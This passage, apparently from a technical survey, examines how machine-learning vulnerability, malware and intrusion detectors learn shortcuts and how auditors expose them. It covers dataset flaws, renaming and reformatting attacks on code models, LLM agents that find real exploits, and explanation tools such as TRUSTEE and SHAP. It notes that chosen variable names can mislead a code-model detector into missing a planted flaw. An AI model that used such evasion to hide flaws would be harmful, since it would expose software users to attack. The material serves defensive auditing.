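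Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to avoid these faults. They merged four earlier datasets and removed duplicates, including those that differed only in spacing. They labelled a function as vulnerable only if the security commit changed no other function, or if it was identified in the official description of the vulnerability. In manual checks, the first rule was right 86% of the time and the second 92%. They used the oldest 80% of the data for training and the newest 10% for testing, and kept all the functions from a commit in the same set.

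In the best-known result, StarCoder2, a seven-billion-parameter language model for code, was trained on BigVul and had an F1 of 68.26% on BigVul's test set but 3.09% on PrimeVul's. It flagged almost nothing in PrimeVul, so its F1 there was lower than the 5% it would have got by flagging every function, even though its accuracy was 97%.

Removing duplicated and mislabelled samples explains only part of the 65-point fall in F1, though *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) attributes the fall to this removal. When Ding and colleagues trained StarCoder2 on PrimeVul itself, its F1 reached 18.05%, so about 15 of the lost points came from training on one dataset and testing on another. PrimeVul also has a smaller share of vulnerable functions, which lowers F1 even for an equally good detector.

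The retrained model's F1 of 18% was still far too low for practical use. With its false-positive rate capped at 0.5%, it missed 89.6% of the vulnerable functions in the PrimeVul test set, finding about 72 of 695 and raising up to 126 false alarms. These figures describe 2024 models and are out of date as a measure of what AI can find, but they are still good evidence of how much a dataset can inflate a score.

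PrimeVul's cleaner labels did not remove every shortcut. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) described each function in the dataset by 23 simple counts, such as its loops, return statements and local variables. A classifier trained only on these counts had an F1 of 20.3%, compared with 20.7% for UniXcoder, the best of the language models they trained. Using only the number of local variables, a classifier reached over 90% of the score from all 23 counts. Removing any single count made little difference, since most of them measure size or complexity.

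The language models could have reached equal scores without relying on size. To test whether they relied on it, Weissberg and colleagues took earlier and later versions of each function from its project's history and compared the change in the counts with the change in a model's prediction. The counts explained 42% of the variation in UniXcoder's predictions and 25% in LineVul's, but almost none for the two largest models, StarCoder2 and CodeGen 2.5. Their causal interpretation of the UniXcoder and LineVul results is too strong, because a real commit changes much more than the counts, and a model may have reacted to something else in the same edit. It remains unclear what the two largest models relied on.

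### Formatting and names

Many projects use tools that enforce a house style for line breaks, spacing and indentation. If one project supplies more of the vulnerable functions than another, its style predicts the label. *Broken Promises* (Imgrund, Ganz et al., 2023) gives an example from PHP's source code. LineVul correctly flagged a function there, but it pointed to a harmless line that filled a table of decimal numbers with zeros. The flaw was a few lines further down, where the program converted a value without checking its type. In the training data, the word "float" and the double braces on the harmless line had appeared together in 198 vulnerable functions and 67 safe ones. LineVul labelled the function as safe after small edits that didn't change its behaviour.

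Imgrund and colleagues then reformatted BigVul's test functions in four widely used styles. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of vulnerable and safe functions labelled correctly, so guessing scores 50%. CodeT5+, another language model for code, fell from 94.6% to about 59%, and LineVul from 93.1% to between 57% and 59%. Three older or graph-based detectors scored only 62% to 64% on the original code, but reformatting hardly changed their scores. A developer who chose a detector by its score on the original test would have picked one of the two that did worst on the reformatted code.

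The paper summarises such losses as a confounding effect:

c = (Σₐ P(a) · Mₐ − M) / M

M is the balanced accuracy on the original code, and Mₐ is the accuracy after transformation a. The weight P(a) depends on how natural the transformed code is, as measured by a language model, so ordinary reformatting counts for more than bizarre rewriting. For CodeT5+, the weighted average is 59.1%, which gives c = (59.1 − 94.6) / 94.6, or a loss of 38%. This is larger than the loss of up to 30% reported in the paper's abstract.

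Shortcut learning may not explain all of this loss. The models had trained on the original formatting, so an unfamiliar layout could cause errors even if layout had never predicted the label. But LineVul also scored 50%, no better than guessing, on functions from a separate collection of Chromium and Debian code. The reformatting test was a much better guide to this result than the original test score.

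Names in code can mislead a detector in a similar way, though careless testing won't reveal this. In *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2024) took a function that leaked memory, meaning it didn't release memory it had reserved. CodeBERT, a third language model for code, gave the function a 95% probability of being vulnerable. After they renamed three variables, the probability fell to 23%, although the leak was still there.

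The effect of renaming variables depended on the new names. When Rahman and colleagues chose names at random, CodeBERT's F1 on BigVul fell only from 0.36 to 0.32. It fell to 0.21 when they gave vulnerable functions the names most typical of safe ones, and safe functions the names most typical of vulnerable ones. An auditor who tried only random names would have concluded that names hardly mattered. The second test is the relevant one for a developer who wants to slip a flaw into a shared project, because that developer can easily choose the variable names.

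The names of library functions had a larger effect. When Rahman and colleagues inserted calls typical of the opposite class into code that could never run, CodeBERT's F1 dropped to 0.10. Inserting other dead code left it at 0.35. Unlike a variable name, a library call can be real evidence, since many overflows involve a few functions that copy text without checking its length. CodeBERT may therefore have learned accidental links between calls and labels, or it may have learned sensible ones without detecting that the inserted calls never ran.

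### Why one function is often not enough

Even when labels are correct and names and formatting are neutral, the code given to most detectors may not be enough to determine whether it is vulnerable. Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers on learned vulnerability detection, published from 2020 to 2024 in twelve leading conferences and journals. In 88% of them, the detector classified each function in isolation. *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) still works at the level of single functions.

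Risse and colleagues illustrate the problem with CVE-2021-29599, a vulnerability in TensorFlow Lite, which runs machine-learning models on phones and other small devices. The function ResizeOutputTensors divides an array into equal parts. Its caller supplies the number of parts, num_splits. Before calculating the size of each part, the function checks that the array's size is an exact multiple of num_splits. If num_splits is zero, this check divides by zero and the program crashes.

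Nothing in ResizeOutputTensors rules out a zero, but its callers might. If every caller rejects zero first, the function is safe. If even one caller reads the number from a file an attacker can supply and passes it on without checking it, the attacker can crash the program. The function's code is the same in both cases, so a detector given only that code must give the same answer for both and will be wrong about one of them.

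Of the 300 functions that Risse and colleagues sampled, 151 were actually vulnerable, and in all 151 the flaw depended on something outside the function, usually the behaviour of another function or the values that a caller could pass in. They also tried to invent contexts that would make 90 functions labelled as safe vulnerable, and succeeded for 82. This second result is weaker evidence than the first, because almost any C function that uses a pointer will crash if a caller passes an invalid one.

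A single function can still contain some evidence of risk. A function that divides by an unchecked parameter is presumably riskier than one that doesn't, so a detector could fairly give it a higher score, even if nobody can be sure whether either is vulnerable. The missing context rules out near-certainty, yet the reported results for some detectors were nearly perfect.

### What word counts can show

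To find out how such scores were possible, Risse and colleagues trained a gradient boosting classifier, the same type of model as LightGBM, only on how many times each word occurred in a function. The classifier had no information about word order or code structure. The table's F1 scores for word counts and for the best published detectors come from their paper. The other two F1 rows follow from the percentages at the top.

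| | BigVul | Devign | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions labelled vulnerable | 4.5% | 47.9% | 5.4% |
| Sampled "vulnerable" labels that were correct | 39% | 47% | 65% |
| F1 from flagging every function | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| F1 from flagging exactly the real flaws | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| F1 from word counts | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Best published F1 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

The clearest result comes from BigVul, where word counts alone came within ten points of the best detector, so a detector can score high on this dataset without analysing how the code works. In a sample of the functions labelled vulnerable, only 39% really had the flaw. If that sample is typical and the safe labels are right, a perfect detector would have an F1 of about 0.56. A detector that scores 0.96 must therefore also be predicting most of the wrong labels, which it can only do from other features those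 functions share or by recognising copies.

On Devign, accuracy is more informative than F1 because flagging every function as vulnerable already gives an F1 of 0.65. Labeling every function "safe" would be 52% accurate, while a classifier based on word counts reached 63% and the best detector 68%. On DiverseVul, the word-count classifier did barely better than flagging every function, so either the dataset has fewer word-level shortcuts or they are too subtle for this classifier.

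The experiment does not show how any particular detector works. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove that leading detectors rely on spurious features, but later in the paper they call spurious correlations the only plausible explanation for the good results. That claim is stronger than the word counts support, because some words, such as the name of an unsafe copying function, are legitimate evidence of a vulnerability. To find out what a given detector uses, an auditor has to change a feature and see whether the predictions change, as Imgrund and Rahman did. Another such test is to compare a detector's predictions for a vulnerable function and its repaired version. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) reports that leading detectors could not tell the two apart.

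### Finders that run the code

Risse and colleagues suggested that a detector should prove a vulnerability with a test case that exploits it. By 2026 the strongest systems did roughly this. They are language model agents, which can search an entire project, run programs and decide what to try next.

In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported more than 500 validated high-severity vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in open-source software. In April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave a fuller account of the method, describing a search with a newer model. The model first ranks each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. Separate agents take one file each, starting with the highest ranked. Each agent reads the code, identifies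 a possible flaw and runs the project to test it, adding debugging code if necessary. The agent then reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with an input that triggers it. Another agent judges whether the reported flaw is real and important.

Much of the confirmation comes from AddressSanitizer, a tool that adds checks to a program and reports when the program uses memory it shouldn't. One confirmed flaw was in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. In that table, the number 65,535 means that a part belongs to no slice. Real videos have only a few slices per frame, but Claude Mythos Preview found that a frame with 65,536 slices would contain a real slice numbered 65,535. FFmpeg would then treat an empty position as part of that slice and write outside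 its memory. The flaw was 16 years old and depended on how the table, the slice counter and the file format interacted.

Other organisations have built similar systems. In *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, the startup AISLE reports that its system found all twelve new vulnerabilities in the encryption library OpenSSL in January 2026, and that people chose the targets but did not do the searching. *OpenAnt* (2026) presents an open-source system that combines conventional program analysis, a language model and tests on running code. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, recommends using a separate agent to validate findings and not letting that agent file its own. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* reports that human consultants at Google reproduce every exploit before a finding counts.

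Running the code keeps the shortcuts described so far out of the final decision. An agent may become suspicious because of a project's formatting, a function's length or a variable called "inverse", but none of these can make a program write outside its memory. The result does not depend on whether a developer changed the function in a security commit. Carlini and colleagues sent 112 reports from Opus 4.6 to the makers of the Firefox browser, and all 112 were real.

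A crash shows that a function is vulnerable in context only if an attacker could supply the input that causes it. An agent could write a short program that calls ResizeOutputTensors directly with zero and crashes every time. This would confirm the division by zero, but not that any caller in TensorFlow Lite lets a zero through. An auditor reviewing such a report should therefore check that the proof starts from input an outsider controls, such as a file or a network message.

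### What a confirmed crash leaves open

Execution can confirm that a reported flaw is real, but it can't show which flaws the system missed. Shortcuts can still affect where an agent looks. Opus 4.6 found one flaw by reading a past security fix and searching for similar code that nobody had repaired, and another by looking for calls to functions known to be risky. Human experts do the same, which is sensible when time is limited. But a new kind of flaw, or one in a file ranked 1, may never be tested. Auditors could check the ranking by searching a random sample of low-ranked files as thoroughly as higher-ranked ones and counting the flaws they find.

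How a system's findings are confirmed also affects what it finds. Both Anthropic accounts focus on memory errors, partly because these are easy to verify. A program with a logic error, such as letting a customer apply the same refund twice, keeps running normally, and AddressSanitizer reports nothing. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tested six systems on 132 real flaws in business logic, 69 of which no system found. The systems did better when a flaw concerned who was allowed to do something, and worse when finding it required understanding what the code was for. Stronger models may have since narrowed this gap.

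Using several systems helps less than it would if their misses were independent, because they tend to miss the same flaws. In that test, the average system found about 21% of the flaws. With independent misses, all six together would have missed at most 32 flaws instead of 69. Ghanem hypothesizes that the same problem arises when related models write code and then test it, since both will probably treat the same mistakes as normal. He says nobody has yet measured this directly across writing, defending and testing code.

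Estimating recall requires a complete list of the flaws in a project, which real projects lack. To create a known set, the organisers of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, planted 63 flaws in real software. Ghanem reports that the finalists' systems, without human help, found 54 of them, a recall of 86%, as well as 18 previously unknown real flaws. The 86% applies only to the kinds of flaws the organisers planted. A model tested on published vulnerabilities may have been trained on descriptions of them. Carlini and colleagues therefore switched to undiscovered flaws, which rules out memorisation but leaves the number of missed flaws unknown.

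False alarms are harder to judge when no code has been run. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* criticizes Anthropic for not publishing how often Mythos Preview wrongly flagged code. It also notes that similar models have reported convincing but imaginary flaws in code that developers had already fixed. The 112 confirmed Firefox reports partly address this concern for memory errors, but they came from the earlier model.

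A model that only reads the code can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked ten language models to judge 114 vulnerable code samples and their repaired versions and to name the cause of any flaw. In 30.3% of the correct verdicts, the reasoning was wrong. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labelled a function as vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a call to sprintf, which writes formatted text. The flaw was in a call to strncpy, which copies text, and the model had described that call as good practice. A developer who followed the model's explanation would have rewritten the harmless line and left the vulnerability in place.

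## Finding shortcuts by explaining the model's decisions

Lu and colleagues could check the language models' reasoning because the models output it as text. Most security classifiers output only a label or a score, so an auditor has to reconstruct what a decision depended on. The auditor can train a surrogate tree, a small decision tree that imitates the whole classifier and has rules people can read. Another approach is attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributed to a single prediction.

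### Imitating a classifier with a small tree

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, introduced TRUSTEE, a program that extracts such a tree from any classifier. It needs only a set of records, usually the training data, and a way to obtain the classifier's prediction for each one. It works as follows:

1. Query the classifier on every record and use its answers in place of the true labels.
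2. Draw a random sample of the records (30% is the suggested starting point), fit a decision tree to part of the sample and test it on the rest.
3. Wherever the tree and the classifier disagree, add those records to the pool again with the classifier's answers, so that later trees see more of the difficult cases.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 50 times and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
5. Prune that tree to the few branches that cover the most records, for example the top ten.
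6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 about ten times and choose the tree whose predictions agree most often with those of the other trees.

Fidelity measures how closely the tree matches the classifier, not how often the tree is right. TRUSTEE calculates it as an F1 score, using the classifier's answers in place of the true labels. A tree with a fidelity of 1 therefore misses every attack that the classifier misses.

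Pruning is necessary because a tree that imitates the model accurately can be too large to read. The unpruned tree for one intrusion detector had 899 nodes. Step 6 guards against an unlucky sample. When Jacobs and colleagues ran the program 50 times without this step, a few of the trees agreed with the others on only about 80% of records.

TRUSTEE then produces a trust report, which shows the tree, the share of records that follows each branch, and the distribution of each important feature. If a few features are enough to classify nearly every record, the classifier may have learned a shortcut or the task may be easy, and an expert has to decide which.

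### What the trees exposed

Jacobs and colleagues examined a neural network that separates VPN traffic, which travels through an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic. It reads the first 784 bytes of each session, and its developers had reported almost perfect results. TRUSTEE reduced it to a tree with three yes-or-no questions, each about one byte, and the tree matched the network on every test case.

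The first test was whether byte 49 was 17 or less. About 90% of the VPN recordings lacked the Ethernet header that the other recordings had, so byte 49 held different fields in the two classes. In most VPN recordings, it was the protocol number, 6 for TCP or 17 for UDP. In the other recordings, it was part of the sending machine's hardware address and was nearly always larger than 17, so the test could separate the classes by a difference in how the files had been saved.

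Jacobs and colleagues then gave the three bytes in the VPN samples values typical of other traffic. If the network had followed the tree's rules, it would have misclassified all of these samples, but its F1 stayed at 0.955. F1 fell to 0.856 when they altered bytes 32 to 63, and to 0.398 when they altered the first 128 bytes. The missing header had shifted many fields at once, so many bytes carried the same signal. The tree used only three of these bytes, but the network could still classify traffic without relying on them. Perfect fidelity on the test data therefore did not mean that the tree and the network used the same features.

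The same problem can make a classifier look better than it is. In a Heartbleed attack, someone sends a server a message with an overstated length, and the server fills the gap in its reply with data from its memory. Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest on CICIDS2017 and pruned its surrogate tree to three branches. The top rule labelled a flow as Heartbleed if the server's largest packet exceeded about 12,000 bytes. Packet size looks like a core feature here, since the attack works by triggering an oversized reply.

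But the recorded attackers also kept their connections open between messages, so the total time between the server's packets separated these attacks from other traffic almost perfectly too. Jacobs and colleagues ran 1,000 new attacks with the same tool and closed each connection after the reply. The forest detected none of them. The largest packets were about as big as before, so the tree's top rule should still have detected the attacks. Although the tree had a fidelity of 0.99 on the old data, its predictions apparently differed from the forest's on every new attack. An auditor who had read only the top rule could easily have approved the forest.

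An auditor can also remove the features a tree exposes, retrain the classifier and extract a new tree. Jacobs and colleagues did this with nPrintML, a detector that reads 4,480 individual bits from packet headers. Its first tree relied on time-to-live bits. They kept removing prominent features until only one group of optional TCP fields remained, and the retrained detector still had an F1 of 0.990 on CICIDS2017. On traffic from their own campus, the original detector's average F1 was 0.28, and it recognised none of 1,344 denial-of-service flows. Removing shortcuts one at a time would have achieved little here because the dataset contained so many.

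### Packed and unpacked malware

*Beyond the Wrapper* (Mohammed and Zhang, May 2026) applied TRUSTEE to malware classifiers that examine Windows programs without running them, to find out whether the classifiers recognise malicious behaviour or merely packing. Packing compresses or encrypts a program, hiding its code until it runs. Some software companies pack their products to protect them, but malware authors use packing more often, so it predicts the label.

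Mohammed and Zhang built six mixes of 8,792 files each. Packed malware made up half of each mix, and the harmless half ranged from entirely unpacked in the first mix to entirely packed in the sixth. For each mix, they trained a neural network five times, ran TRUSTEE on the result, and looked up the most important features in the program files by hand.

In the first mix, the top feature in four of the five runs was the string "QQSV", the bytes of four machine instructions that Microsoft's compiler often produces in a row. It occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 harmless programs but in fewer than 400 of the malicious ones, because packing scrambles the instructions. Once the mix included packed harmless files, the top features were mostly byte patterns from digital certificates, which identify a program's publisher. In one run on the third mix, such a pattern occurred in 63% of harmless files and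 4% of malicious ones. Certificate patterns were still the top features in the sixth mix, where packing could no longer separate the classes.

Across all the mixes, Mohammed and Zhang judged 85–90% of the important features to be unrelated to malicious behaviour. A second type of classifier, XGBoost, relied on the same kinds of features. This is good evidence that balancing a dataset against one known shortcut can lead a classifier to rely on another.

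This is weaker evidence that such classifiers cannot learn behaviour. No mix contained unpacked malware, whose code is readable, and in the sixth mix most of the harmless code was scrambled too, so the classifiers had little except artefacts to learn from. The 85–90% figure also describes features in the trees, and the paper doesn't report how closely the trees match the classifiers' decisions. If many features carry the same signal, as in the VPN case, the tree may split on one that the classifier hardly uses.

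The repeated runs were also less independent than they seem. The dataset contained only 4,396 unpacked harmless programs, so all five runs of the first mix used the same harmless files. In a separate test on EMBER, another malware dataset, two of three trees relied on a single feature, and that feature differed between runs. Mohammed and Zhang concluded that the classifier depended on one feature at a time. An equally plausible explanation is that the trees were too simple to represent the classifier.

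### Scoring features one prediction at a time

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a classifier's prediction for a single input. LIME makes many altered copies of the input and obtains the classifier's score for each. It then fits a linear model with a small number of features to these scores, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The linear model's weights are the explanation, and they describe the classifier only near that input.

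Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. Its predictions relied partly on the word "Posting", which came from the message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. LIME alters copies of a post at random, so a second run can give the words different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty.

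Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which starts from the classifier's average score and reveals the input's features one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in the expected score when SHAP reveals it. The change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_A [ |A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A) ]

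Here n is the number of features, A runs over every set of features without feature i, and v(A) is the expected score when only the features in A are known. The factorial factor is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in A come before i.

For example, in the two-feature classifier from the first section, S, the time-to-live value, agreed with the label 95% of the time, and Z, the sign of port scanning, agreed 85% of the time. The classifier scores a flow with a suspicious time-to-live value but no sign of scanning as 77% likely to be an attack. Before SHAP reveals any feature, the expected score is 50%. If SHAP reveals S first, the score rises to 95%, and Z then lowers it to 77%. If it reveals Z first, the score falls to 15%, and S then raises it to 77%. S adds 45 points in the first order and 62 in the second, an average of about 54. Z subtracts 18 points in the first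 order and 35 in the second, an average of about 26.

These figures use the exact expected scores, which are hard to calculate for a real classifier. Lundberg and Lee describe a common approximation that treats the features as independent and replaces unknown values with values from other records. In the example, this gives S 38 points and Z minus 11. S still matters most, but Z's contribution has more than halved, even though the classifier and the flow are the same.

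Integrated Gradients is a method for models such as neural networks, whose scores change smoothly with their inputs. It starts from a neutral baseline, for instance a record of zeros, and moves in a straight line to the actual input. Along the way it measures how sensitive the score is to each feature. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating line-level localization ability of learning-based code vulnerability detection models*, give the formula as:

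IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The first factor is the difference between the feature's actual value xᵢ and its baseline value x′ᵢ. The integral is the average sensitivity of the score f to that feature as α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, used SHAP and LIME to audit a botnet detector trained on CTU-13. SHAP showed that the detector relied heavily on the destination port, the source port and the time at which a flow started. To test the effect of start time, they took a harmless flow that the detector had scored as 65% likely to be malicious and moved its start time back four weeks. The detector then scored it as 94% likely to be harmless. When they removed the start time and source port and retrained the detector, its balanced accuracy fell from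 86.4% to 74.4%. The lower figure is probably closer to what the detector could achieve on another network.

Attributions can be hard to interpret without the training data. In one missed attack, port 3389, which Microsoft's remote desktop service uses, pushed the score strongly towards harmless, even though attackers often target that service. The reason was that most of the machines that used the port in the training data, CTU-13, were harmless.

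SHAP and LIME also disagreed on 25.5% of the top three features over 140 flows. For one false alarm, SHAP gave the most weight to the state of the connection, while LIME gave it almost none and ranked the source port first. The methods measure different things, so a disagreement does not mean that either is wrong. But an auditor who runs only one may miss a feature that the other would reveal.

### Which lines of code drove the prediction

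When a dataset marks the lines that contain a flaw, an auditor can measure whether a detector relied on them. Pintore and colleagues call their measure Detection Alignment. They first use an attribution method to score every token in a function, add up the scores on each line and rescale the totals to lie between 0 and 1. They then compare these relevance scores with the marked lines:

DA = Σ min(rₗ, gₗ) / Σ max(rₗ, gₗ)

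The sums run over all lines, rₗ is the relevance of line l, and gₗ is 1 if the dataset marks the line as flawed and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 1 means the prediction depended only on the marked lines. A vulnerable function that the detector misses counts as 0.

Pintore and colleagues trained three language models for code on different datasets and tested them all on BigVul. The table shows their alignment as measured by Integrated Gradients and by attention, the internal weights a model uses to relate each token to the others.

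| Training data | Detector | F1 | Alignment, Integrated Gradients | Alignment, first-layer attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The detectors could have scored low even if they gave the flawed lines the most relevance, because the measure penalises any relevance given to other lines, and long functions have many of them. Suppose a function has 20 lines and a flaw on one of them. A detector that gave the flawed line a relevance of 1 and every other line 0.5 would rank the right line first, but its alignment would be only 1 / 10.5, or 0.095. Pintore and colleagues also had to cut off 426 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions after 510 tokens, so some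 detectors may never have received the flawed line.

The comparison between detectors is more convincing. Flagging every function in this test set would give an F1 of about 0.10, and the detectors trained on Devign did hardly better. Yet their alignment with the marked lines was as good as that of the detectors with F1 scores above 0.90, so closer attention to those lines did not cause the rise from 0.10 to 0.93. However, the marked lines are doubtful because many of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels are wrong, and a detector may sometimes have been right to ignore them.

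An auditor might follow up a low score by counting how often the code the model relied on appears in the dataset. In one example, a function used strcpy to copy a name without checking its length, which could cause a buffer overflow. CodeBERT, trained on Devign, labelled the function as vulnerable but gave high relevance to a later call to memcpy, another copying function. Among Devign's 10,018 vulnerable samples, 766 contain memcpy and only 36 contain strcpy. Pintore and colleagues take this as a sign of a spurious correlation. To support that, they would also need to know how often memcpy occurs in the safe samples, because a word that is equally common in both classes does not help a model tell them apart.

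### Impossible traffic records

LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all run the classifier on artificial inputs, and in network data many of these inputs could not exist. If LIME changes each feature separately, it can produce a record in which the average packet is larger than the largest one. If SHAP fills in missing features from another record, it can produce a UDP flow with TCP flags set. Integrated Gradients interpolates between a baseline and the real record, so it can produce a record whose protocol is half TCP.

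*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, November 2026) called this problem domain blindness. Suppose two detectors give the same score to every valid record, and so behave identically on real traffic, but only one gives high scores to invalid UDP records with TCP flags. LIME may then report that TCP flags matter to that detector but not to the other.

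El-Mahmoud and colleagues proved that if two detectors agree on every valid record, an explainer that queries only valid records will produce the same explanation for both. Given the same input and random numbers, the explainer makes the same first query to both detectors and gets the same answer, so it makes the same second query, and so on until it produces the explanation. Integrated Gradients needs a stronger condition because it uses slopes as well as scores. Two detectors can agree on every record whose TCP flag is zero and still differ in how quickly their scores would rise if the flag increased.

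They then built protocol-aware versions of the explainers. Their version of LIME first picks a protocol, draws fields such as flags from training records with that protocol, and varies the continuous measurements. It then repairs the record before querying the detector, for instance by setting TCP flags to zero in non-TCP records and recalculating the packet-size range from the largest and smallest sizes.

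Tests of ordinary LIME and a protocol-aware version covered three types of classifier and four intrusion datasets, giving 12 settings. Repeatability was the overlap between the top features in repeated runs on the same record. In six settings, ordinary LIME had a perfect repeatability of 1.0, while the protocol-aware version scored between 0.39 and 0.86, with a mean of 0.575. An auditor who took the perfect scores as a sign of reliability would have been overconfident, since the way an explainer builds its artificial records can make it return the same answer every time.

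In the other six settings, however, the mean repeatability of explanations rose from 0.31 to 0.58 with protocol-aware queries. The new version changed both the sampling and the repair step, so the experiment cannot show which caused the differences. El-Mahmoud and colleagues also did not measure how often ordinary LIME broke protocol rules.

They also tested faithfulness, which should be high if the features with the largest attributions matter most to the detector. They replaced the top features with their average values and correlated the attributions with the resulting drop in the detector's score. The correlation changed sign in five of the 12 comparisons, including all four for the neural network. In four of the five it went from positive to negative, so by this measure the protocol-aware explanations were often worse. But the test cannot settle which version is better, because replacing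 features with averages can create impossible records, the same flaw found in the explanations it is supposed to check.

An audit should record the explainer's queries and check them against the rules of the protocol. Protocol-aware LIME took about 1.7 seconds per explanation, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for ordinary LIME. Explaining 1,000 predictions with the protocol-aware version would take about half an hour, which is acceptable for an occasional audit. The methods will still disagree even when the queries are valid. The average rank correlation between feature rankings was only about 0.26 to 0.31 across pairs of classifiers and explainers.

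### From reliance to harm

An explanation can show that a classifier relies on a feature, but not whether that reliance is harmful. SHAP identified start time as important to the botnet detector, and changing the start time changed the prediction, which confirmed that the detector relied on it. In the two-feature example, however, S would receive the same 54 points if it were a core feature that predicted attacks equally well on every network. SHAP uses only the classifier and the data it is given, which don't show how reliable the feature is elsewhere. Finding that out requires data from another environment or experiments that change the feature.

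Jacobs and colleagues found that Kitsune's anomaly scores for Mirai, malware that takes over household devices, depended mainly on the number of packets per unit of time. Traffic volume is a sensible sign of an attack that floods a network. The harm of relying on it became clear only when the researchers spaced out the attack's packets and the scores fell into the range of harmless traffic.

An explanation that shows no shortcut is also poor evidence that none exists. Jacobs and colleagues state that a classifier is not necessarily trustworthy just because they find none of the biases they look for. Pruning may have removed the branch that used the shortcut, or the tree may use a harmless-looking feature that carries the same signal. Nadeem and colleagues add that an attacker can sometimes alter an input to change its explanation without changing its prediction. An auditor who confirms one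 harmful shortcut can therefore reject the classifier, but clean explanations are not enough to approve it, no matter how many there are.

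## Finding shortcuts by changing the data

An auditor can test for a suspected shortcut by editing it and leaving the attack or flaw unchanged. The correct answer stays the same, so if the prediction changes, the classifier relied on the shortcut. The auditor then removes the attack or flaw and leaves everything else unchanged. The correct answer is now "harmless", so if the classifier still raises an alert, it was relying on something else.

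Both tests are necessary because a classifier that always predicts "attack" would pass the test of editing the shortcut, since its predictions never change. The two-feature classifier from the first section would fail both tests because it followed S, the time-to-live value, and ignored Z, the sign of port scanning. Flipping S in every flow would change all of its predictions, and flipping Z would change none. With a sound classifier, flipping Z would change every prediction and flipping S would change none.

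CyberFlowIoT-GICAP is a good candidate for such tests, because one machine sent nearly all the attack flows outside the man-in-the-middle category. An auditor could give these flows the address of an ordinary device without changing their packet counts, sizes or timings. If a detector then classified them as harmless, it had relied on the address. The auditor could also put the attacker's address on harmless flows and count the new alerts. Swapping addresses would reveal little about the man-in-the-middle attacks, because the machines that sent those flows presumably send harmless traffic too. Roy and Minu report that 37% of the man-in-the-middle flows came from the network's data hub and 63% from 30 victim devices.

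An auditor can edit the test data to see what an existing classifier relies on. They can also delete a feature from the training data, retrain the classifier and test it in a new environment to see whether it does better without that feature.

### Removing features one at a time

ShortcutCatcher, a program that Zhao and colleagues published in June 2026, automates this second approach for traffic classifiers. It needs a large training set, a small verification set from another environment, and a check set that it leaves untouched until the end. All three must have labels. The program works as follows:

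1. Train the classifier on the training set and measure its accuracy on the verification set.
2. Rank the features by how much the classifier relies on them, and take the top five.
3. For each of the five, remove it from the training data, retrain the classifier and measure its accuracy on the verification set.
4. Permanently drop the feature whose removal gave the highest accuracy.
5. Retrain without that feature, and save this version if it has the best verification accuracy so far.
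6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no features remain or the time runs out.
7. Test the best saved version on the check set.

The program looks for features that are important on the training data but harmful elsewhere, which is how a shortcut behaves. Recursive feature elimination, a common method, would tend to keep such features because it drops the ones the classifier uses least.

Step 4 drops a feature even when all five removals lower the accuracy. This is useful when several features carry the same signal, since removing one may not help until the others are gone too. The program therefore also removes good features eventually, so it has to save the best version along the way.

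A full run on one dataset took 86 rounds and about two and a half hours on a single machine. Each round trains the classifier about six times, so the run needed roughly 500 trainings. Trying every combination of 86 features would need about 8 × 10²⁵ trainings. The early rounds usually identify the most harmful features, so an auditor can stop well before the end.

Zhao and colleagues tested the program on four public datasets. They trained on older traffic and used later traffic for the verification and check sets. To imitate a different network, they also replaced the addresses in the later traffic, shifted its TCP timestamps by random amounts and recalculated its checksums. The table gives the macro-F1 of a random forest, in percent.

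| Task | Test data from the training environment | Imitated new network, all features | Imitated new network, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six types of service over a VPN | 53.9 | 11.4 | 36.4 |
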